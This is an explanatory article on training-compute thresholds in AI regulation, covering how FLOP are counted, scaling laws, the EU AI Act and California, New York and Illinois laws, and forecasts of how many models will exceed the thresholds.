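# Safety thresholds for the largest AI models, and what developers can do about them together

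## What training compute is and why model size became a safety measure

Safety thresholds for AI are cutoffs that determine which models, usually the largest or most capable, are subject to extra precautions. Governments set them in law, and AI companies set them in their own policies and in agreements with one another. The most common threshold in law is based on training compute, the amount of arithmetic that computers perform while training a model. Training compute became a safety measure, despite having no obvious connection with danger, because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Both relationships are only approximate, and much of the debate about thresholds is over how approximate they are.

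### Parameters, operations and stages of training

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, the developer runs text, images or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. A language model's data is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model usually predicts the next one. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

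A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which for GPT-3 gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, would be the car's speed.

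The number 10^25, which matters in European law, is a one followed by 25 zeros. If all eight billion people alive did one sum every second, they would need about 40 million years to do that many. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a single chip would take about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand chips would take a little over five weeks. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

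The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more. The table applies the A100's rated speed to some of Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one A100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 25 minutes |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 10 weeks |
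| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 32 years |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 250 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,100 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 51,000 years |

The later rows are less certain than they look. Epoch AI marks its GPT-4 figure as low-precision and derives it from the hardware and length of the run. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, but there may be larger ones that nobody has disclosed.

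Parameter counts are a poor substitute for total training compute because many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) describes a model with one trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time.

Developers first pre-train a model on a large and varied body of data, which gives it general knowledge and has traditionally taken nearly all the compute. Post-training then refines the model through fine-tuning on narrower data and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning took around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. They also cited estimates that post-training improvements can be worth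 as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Post-training has since become more important. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The faster growth roughly coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

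When a model works through a problem at length, it uses inference compute, the operations a finished model performs each time it answers or acts. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run. But the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count any of it.

Capabilities can also pass from one developer to another without the compute that produced them. One way is through open weights, where a developer publishes a model's parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it and train it further. Another is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case that involved both. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to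 researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted copies on public websites. The next month, a Stanford group tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600 by training LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model. The $600 excludes the cost of developing LLaMA or the OpenAI model.

### What more compute buys, and what it does not promise

Compute thresholds are based on a regular relationship between training compute and loss, a measure of the error in a model's predictions. As developers increase parameters, data and compute together, loss falls along a smooth curve. In its simplest form the curve is a power law, L = a·C^(−b), where L is loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small runs. Every tenfold increase in C then multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b). *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the discovery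 of this pattern for parameters and data to Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2020, and the name "scaling laws" to Kaplan and colleagues soon after. These curves let developers estimate the loss of an expensive run from a few cheap ones.

Loss is a much weaker guide to the abilities people care about, such as whether a model can write software or plan a cyberattack. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests that an earlier project had run on models of different sizes. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, reversed direction, got worse with scale, fluctuated or showed no trend. Some of this irregularity comes from the testing itself. On one multiple-choice test of common sense, scores changed direction in one project's set-up but followed a clean curve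 in a second project's. The 39 percent therefore depends partly on how the tests are run. The second project's models also had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than the models that thresholds are meant to cover. Still, the results show that a smooth loss curve guarantees little about any given skill.

Sudden jumps in ability worry safety researchers most. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that early models in the development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the compute used for the final model. Some researchers argue that such jumps result from the scoring, because a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual progress towards them. Anderljung and colleagues reply that exact success is often what matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes,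 and that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure would give warning.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding more favourable to using compute as a yardstick. In that research, models with equal loss had equal capabilities, even when those capabilities were hard to predict, as long as the pre-training data stayed the same. More compute is therefore a fair sign of a more capable model overall within one developer's recipe. The comparison is looser between developers, who use different data and methods.

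The link between capability and danger is weaker still. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. Some very large models may be harmless, while a threshold meant for large general-purpose models would have missed a narrow drug-discovery system that Anderljung and colleagues mention. When researchers set that system to look for toxic molecules, it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

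### How size came to stand for danger in 2023

Until 2023, most proposals for regulating AI focused on its uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, argued for starting with the model itself. Its 24 authors came from universities and policy institutes, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defined frontier AI models as highly capable general models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", and gave three reasons why rules for particular uses would miss these models. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. Developers cannot reliably stop users from misusing a model after release. Models also spread quickly, through open release, theft or imitation, to people regulators cannot reach.

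The paper proposed rules that would apply during development, so a developer had to know whether a model was covered before building it. But the paper defined covered models by their dangerous capabilities, which testers can look for only once a model exists. Developers do plan compute carefully in advance, so an appendix suggested, as "one simple approach", covering any general model trained with more than some amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. The chips and electricity for such a run would have cost around $100 million or more at the time, so the rule would not have affected small companies and universities.

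The appendix described drawbacks to a fixed compute threshold. Better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute, so dangerous models would gradually fall below the threshold. Someone could also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further until it crossed. The appendix listed possible fixes, including a threshold that falls over time by formula and a rule covering only models expected to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. It recommended none of these with confidence. Some authors would have preferred to define frontier development by novelty, without any prior judgement about danger.

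President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure of 10^26 that October. It was the first compute threshold any government put into effect. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, but by then the European Union had adopted its own threshold, and US states later followed. Sara Hooker, one of the 24 authors, published a paper in 2024 that questioned whether compute tracks risk at all, and Heim and Koessler wrote partly in answer to her.

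### Three questions, and two kinds of line

Debates about thresholds often confuse three separate matters: which models a rule covers, what their developers must do, and who checks that they have done it. A number such as 10^26 determines only the first. The Biden order and the later state laws in California and New York all use that number but impose different duties. The order required companies to notify the government of large training runs, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of their own safety tests. According to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), the state laws protect whistleblowers, require reports of serious incidents, and make developers publish risk assessments. Under any threshold, the developer alone, an outside assessor, or a regulator can check compliance. It makes little sense to argue over whether the threshold should be 10^25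 or 10^26 without knowing what the rule requires for models above it.

A compute threshold can either trigger scrutiny or set a limit that developers are forbidden to cross. If it triggers scrutiny, a developer that crosses it must report the model or test it, and the test results determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler argue for this use, as does *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, which describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The reason is that a trigger that catches a harmless model takes some of the developer's time and money for tests, whereas a ban would prevent the model from being built at all. Compute is a crude measure, so it can be good enough to trigger scrutiny without being good enough to justify a ban. Heim and Koessler do allow for safeguards that apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided that the developer can drop them if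 they prove unnecessary.

The case for a stricter compute threshold is that tests of a finished model come too late if thieves can steal it before release, or if the tests miss what it can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) takes this concern seriously and outlines a gradual tightening. Companies would at first only notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval. Such a licence falls between a threshold that only triggers scrutiny and a flat prohibition. Compute would determine which runs need permission, but any refusal would depend on the assessment. Under a flat prohibition, compute alone would decide whether a run could go ahead.

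### Who trains the largest models in late 2026

In everyday use, "frontier model" means one of the most capable models of the moment, whether or not it is dangerous. The list changes quickly. In May 2026 Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, counted seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. By November two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

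Fewer companies have enough chips for the very largest runs, and the list changes less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers each used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100s, which are more powerful than A100s. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since it joined Musk's SpaceX) 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, especially for DeepMind, which could have had anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. A developer with one million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

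These totals cover whole companies, whereas a compute threshold applies to a single model. Much of the capacity serves customers. OpenAI, for example, used about half of its 2025 compute for that and the other half for research. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research spending at all three companies it could examine. A developer's total therefore shows what it could train, but little about the size of any particular model.

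OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, sometimes from a rival. Citing a SpaceX securities filing, *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee is training the next Grok model while also supplying computing power to Anthropic, under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Musk said in April that models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training there. Grok 5 had not been released by early December.

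All five developers have American parent companies or headquarters. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has also gone to the United States, and about 10 percent to China. One of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

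## Thresholds set by training compute

A developer has to count the operations that went into a model to know whether a compute threshold covers it. The developer can calculate the total from the model's design or from the chips that trained it, and both calculations are short. Deciding which operations to include is harder. European and American lawmakers have made different choices about this, and those choices can determine whether the law applies to a model close to a threshold.

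### Two ways to count

Counting operations from a model's design uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula as C ≈ 6 · P · D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

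Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25, but less than two-fifths of the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York frontier laws. European law therefore counts the model among the riskiest, while the two state laws don't cover it.

D, the number of training tokens, includes repeats. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. In another pair of examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to only 7.5 × 10^22.

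The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Microsoft's trillion-parameter model uses only 35 billion at a time, so P should be 35 billion. Using the full trillion would overstate the compute almost 29-fold.

Training compute can also be calculated from the chips used, as C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak they achieved. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50 percent utilisation, which the Commission assumes in one of its examples, the 405-billion-parameter model would need about 21 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips for 55 days. A developer knows its chip-hours from its own logs or its cloud bill, but utilisation is less certain. If it was 40 percent instead, the same chip-hours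 would amount to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers may use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent and write down their assumptions. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the margin makes no difference, since any figure from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 is above the European threshold and below the American one. It matters for estimates between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, where the true figure could be on either side of the European threshold.

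The Commission also wants every operation to count equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips perform low-precision arithmetic faster, so a developer that switches to it can reach a larger total in the same number of chip-hours, although each operation is less precise.

### What belongs in the total

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They give three reasons: research on scaling laws relates performance to pre-training compute, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and developers fine-tune the same model so many times that recounting after each round would be a heavy burden. The second reason was sound in 2024 but has weakened as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning. The third still applies, especially when many different companies fine-tune the same model.

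Lawmakers have gone the other way. The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its preamble names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as things to include. (Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced.) The European Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It then works through the awkward cases:

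- Generating synthetic data counts if the data is private, and so do the samples the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count.
- Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible does not count, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data.
- Failed experiments and exploratory research do not count if their only product is what the staff learned from them. Safety tests don't count either.
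- If a developer builds a model by merging or starting from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts.
- If a developer distils a model from a larger one, the compute that trained the larger model does not count.

The last two rules treat merging and distillation differently, even though both transfer abilities from an old model to a new one. The old model's compute counts toward the new model's total after merging but not after distillation. A small model distilled from a very large one can therefore have a low official total and unusually strong abilities for its size. The rule on public data also has an odd effect, since a developer could apparently lower its count by publishing the synthetic data it generated. The Commission does not mention the trial answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning, but the general rule appears to cover them.

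Judging by Epoch AI's figures on research spending, leaving out experiments excludes a large amount of computing. The exclusion makes sense because the threshold is meant to track what a particular model can do, but it means the official figure is no guide to what the model cost to develop.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of rule matters. It applies three of the rules to the same model: Heim and Koessler's proposal, the wording of the California and New York laws, and the European guidelines.

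| Activity | FLOP | Pre-training only | State laws | European guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 9 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 4 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 3 × 10^24 | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 5 × 10^24 | No | Not mentioned | No |
| Training the larger model it was distilled from | 4 × 10^25 | No | Not mentioned | No |
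| **Total** | | **9 × 10^24** | **At least 1.3 × 10^25** | **1.6 × 10^25** |

This model is well above the European threshold under the Commission's rule but would fall below it under the pre-training rule. Developers' compute figures are comparable only if they follow the same rule, and press reports of a model's compute rarely specify which rule was used.

### Changes to someone else's model

Developers often build on a model that another company has released, and it is not obvious whose total should include the compute used for the original training. If the original developer does further work on its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the existing total. If a different company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as the "provider", the Act's term for whoever is legally responsible for a model, if the modification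 took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP, the same amount as the European threshold, to modify the model without becoming its provider. The Commission uses a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute if the model is larger, so a fixed figure would treat large and small models unequally. If the company does not know the original training compute and cannot estimate it, the test becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model already classed as posing systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so in this example the test would be stricter for a company that could not estimate the original compute.

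A company that passes the test with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently be that large and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

The rule also seems to leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is over the threshold, but the first company never crossed it. The second company added less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider. However, the one-third figure is only indicative of whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or risk, and the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification did.

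The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no fractional threshold for later training. It counts the compute used in the original run and in any significant later training, including a developer's work on "a preceding foundation model". Read alone, that could cover anyone who lightly fine-tunes a very large open model. But the bill defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The more natural reading is that the company must have used the compute itself. New York uses the same words. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers there. It is less certain whether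 companies that substantially retrain such models are.

### How the laws word their thresholds

The EU AI Act uses training compute to help identify general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is "presumed" to have them under Article 51(2) when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of users and the quality of its training data.

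The European Commission uses a second compute figure to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. It looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both conditions but is still not general-purpose, because it can do only one thing. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's consultation paper had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that the models below 10^23 in its sample were academic and non-profit research projects.

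Both figures still apply after the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the 10^25 threshold and still gives 10^23 as the indicative figure for general-purpose models. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the guidelines matter in practice because the Commission enforces the Act and has said that it will follow them. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on August 2, 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

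President Biden's Executive Order 14110, as quoted by Heim and Koessler, had a broader definition. It covered "any model" trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", whether or not the model was general-purpose. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Heim and Koessler were unsure about the biological threshold. Specialised biology models need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, so a rule that covers them also covers many small laboratories, and there is less evidence that compute predicts what such models can do. The order was later revoked, and the published definitions in the California and New York laws that followed include no separate biological threshold.

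California's law, which the governor signed in September 2025, returned to the general figure by defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that bill set a threshold of both 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million, and it also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

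New York began with a test similar to SB 1047's and ended up with California's wording. The RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, combined 10^26 operations with a $100 million compute cost, and it separately covered models distilled from one that met the test, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The governor signed a replacement on March 27, 2026, with enforcement from January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The replacement bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines foundation model, frontier model and compute in almost the same words as California. It removes the cost test and the clause on distillation. That clause had addressed a weakness that the European guidelines leave open, but New York had to drop it to share one definition with California.

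Illinois became the third state with a safety law for the largest AI models on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three laws as nearly identical. All three laws also use revenue tests to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

| Rule | Threshold | Models covered | Can the developer contest it? | Status in December 2026 |
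| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | General-purpose | Yes | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (10^23 for biological data) | Any | No | Revoked in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Foundation models | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Foundation models | No | Enforced from January 2027 |
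| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly identical to California | Nearly identical to California | No separate procedure reported | Signed July 2026 |

The European threshold covers only floating-point operations, while the American ones also cover integer operations, which work on whole numbers. This difference has had no practical effect so far, but Heim and Koessler advised the EU to drop "floating-point" because developers might one day train models with other kinds of arithmetic.

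### Rebutting the European presumption

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips to a large run well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep tracking compute, since later training can push the model over. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, even though it may be off by 30 percent.

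The developer can argue in the same notification that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission treats this as a standard that changes over time, and it also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The 405-billion-parameter model used less than a tenth of the estimated compute of Grok 4, so its developer would have a reasonable case in late 2026, though it would not have had one in 2023.

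A developer cannot win an objection by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with strong safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce, and the safeguards count towards meeting the duties instead. The duties apply until the Commission accepts the objection. Even after that, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds.

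California has no equivalent. Its law classes a foundation model as a frontier model if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable or dangerous the model is. The California Legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary. A fixed definition does give developers certainty, because they can apply it without waiting for an official to weigh benchmark scores.

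### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds with a six-premise argument. They list what a regulator needs from a measure and argue that training compute meets more of those needs than any other measure.

Training compute loosely tracks risk because more compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models pose more risk. Heim and Koessler give two reasons why risk rises with capability. A more capable model is more useful to someone planning harm, and it is also more widely used and relied on, so more people suffer if it fails. They also note that better models may fail less often, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. The amount of harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself, which no property of the model can capture. Critics attack the link between compute and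 risk more than any other premise of the argument for compute thresholds, and the rest of the argument is weak without it.

Compute is also a single number that a developer can calculate easily and at little cost, and it doesn't go out of date as benchmarks do. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for calculating it but consider the details unimportant, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. The details are unimportant for a model far above or below the threshold, but for one within a factor of two, the choice of what to include can decide whether it crosses the threshold, as the invented example shows. The European guidelines now provide much of the standard method that was missing in 2024.

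The third premise is that the measure is hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable, but cutting compute without changing its methods produces a weaker model. Better algorithms allow the same capability with less compute over time, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary progress, not evasion. Distillation is a more serious problem. A developer can use a large model to produce a smaller one with a much lower compute count, and neither the European guidelines nor the current state laws add the large model's compute to the small one's total.

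Before a training run begins, the developer knows roughly how much compute it will take. This may be the strongest argument for compute thresholds, because the developer can then take precautions during training, such as protecting the weights against theft. Capability test results and user numbers are only available too late for that. The growth of post-training makes the forecast less exact, since a developer may decide on further reinforcement learning months later, but the developer will still know the size of the main run in advance.

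Outsiders can check how much compute a developer used without learning its secrets. The company that rents out the chips can tell how many ran and for how long without seeing the training data or the model's design. A capability claim is harder to confirm without access to the model.

Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers, because using more compute costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a rather low price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. At that rate, the 405-billion-parameter model would cost about $27 million. These figures cover only the chips for the final run, so the full cost of developing such a model is higher. The protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and a well-funded start-up could already afford the $7 million needed to reach the European threshold.

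Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that compute should be an "initial filter". They argue that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and more reversible the requirements attached to it should be, so they would use compute to trigger tests but not to determine the final safeguards. They point to similar filters in other regulation. US environmental officials carry out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler also want most AI rules to ignore compute entirely. A biased hiring tool or a model that infringes copyright does the same harm however much compute it took to train.

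Compute is easier to defend as the most practical measure available than as a good measure of risk. Heim and Koessler agree that direct estimates of risk and tests of capability would be better, but neither is available early or cheaply enough to sort every new model. Anyone who rejects compute thresholds has to name another measure that meets those conditions, or accept that regulators will either examine every model or examine none until after training.

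Existing laws follow the principle fairly closely. The EU attaches obligations to its threshold, including assessing and reducing systemic risks, but gives developers a way to avoid them. The US states offer no such exemption and mostly require disclosure. Illinois also requires developers to have their safety practices independently audited, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. MultiState notes that this requirement applies only to large frontier developers, so the most expensive requirement in Illinois depends on the size of the company as well as the compute used to train the model.

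## Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold written into law stays the same while AI development changes in two ways. Training runs get larger, so more models exceed the threshold each year, which is a reason to raise it. Developers also learn to reach a given ability with less compute, so models that would once have exceeded the threshold fall below it. That is a reason to lower it.

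### More models above the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. It starts from the world's total stock of AI computing and assigns 40 percent of it to training in 2025 and 2026, then 30 percent in later years. It assumes that the largest model uses a share of each year's training compute, usually between 5 and 50 percent. It divides training compute among models of different sizes roughly as developers did from 2017 to 2023, with about 90 percent going to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The table gives the median cumulative number of models at the end of each year across 1,000 runs with different values for the uncertain inputs, along with the range that contained 90 percent of the runs.

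| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecasters also applied their method to 2020–2023, and every true count fell within the predicted range. For 2023, the median prediction was four models above 10^25, which matched the true count. This test gives only limited support for the method, because the inputs came largely from the same years and some rested on only six data points. The medians are probably a little low, since the database includes only models that Epoch AI considers notable.

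Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. That is close to the midpoint between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. Grok 4 later brought that total to three, which is at the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025. The real number above 10^26 may be higher, because eight of the 33 entries have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

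A second projection, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), starts from the money invested in the largest training run instead of the world's stock of chips. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The April forecast's median for the start of 2027 is 24. Both projections use the same database of past models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

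Outsiders can't count these models precisely, because many developers no longer disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI often estimates the missing figures from benchmark scores. When its researchers tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, but Epoch's method put it at 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator that receives compute figures from developers can count more accurately, provided the developers report honestly.

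A threshold that covers 165 models has not necessarily failed. That many models would strain a regulator with a fixed staff, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests either lighter duties for the less risky models or removing some from the rules. But a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with 10^25 in 2023, and a level of ability that deserved scrutiny when one company had it still deserves it when fifty do. The number of models is an argument against the threshold only if experience has shown such models to be harmless, or if lawmakers were worried about the most advanced models in particular. The second condition seems to apply to the EU AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its fixed compute figure fits that definition less well each year.

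### Better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). More recent estimates vary greatly.

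*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then separates the contribution of compute from that of better methods with the equation C = k·ln(F) + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The paper estimates k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a generation share a training recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

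The estimate depends heavily on k. Using only the LLaMA 2 models gives a fourfold yearly fall, and using only the LLaMA 3.1 models gives a twentyfold fall. The full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

A model can be more capable than one trained with more compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gap of about one year's progress at the frontier.

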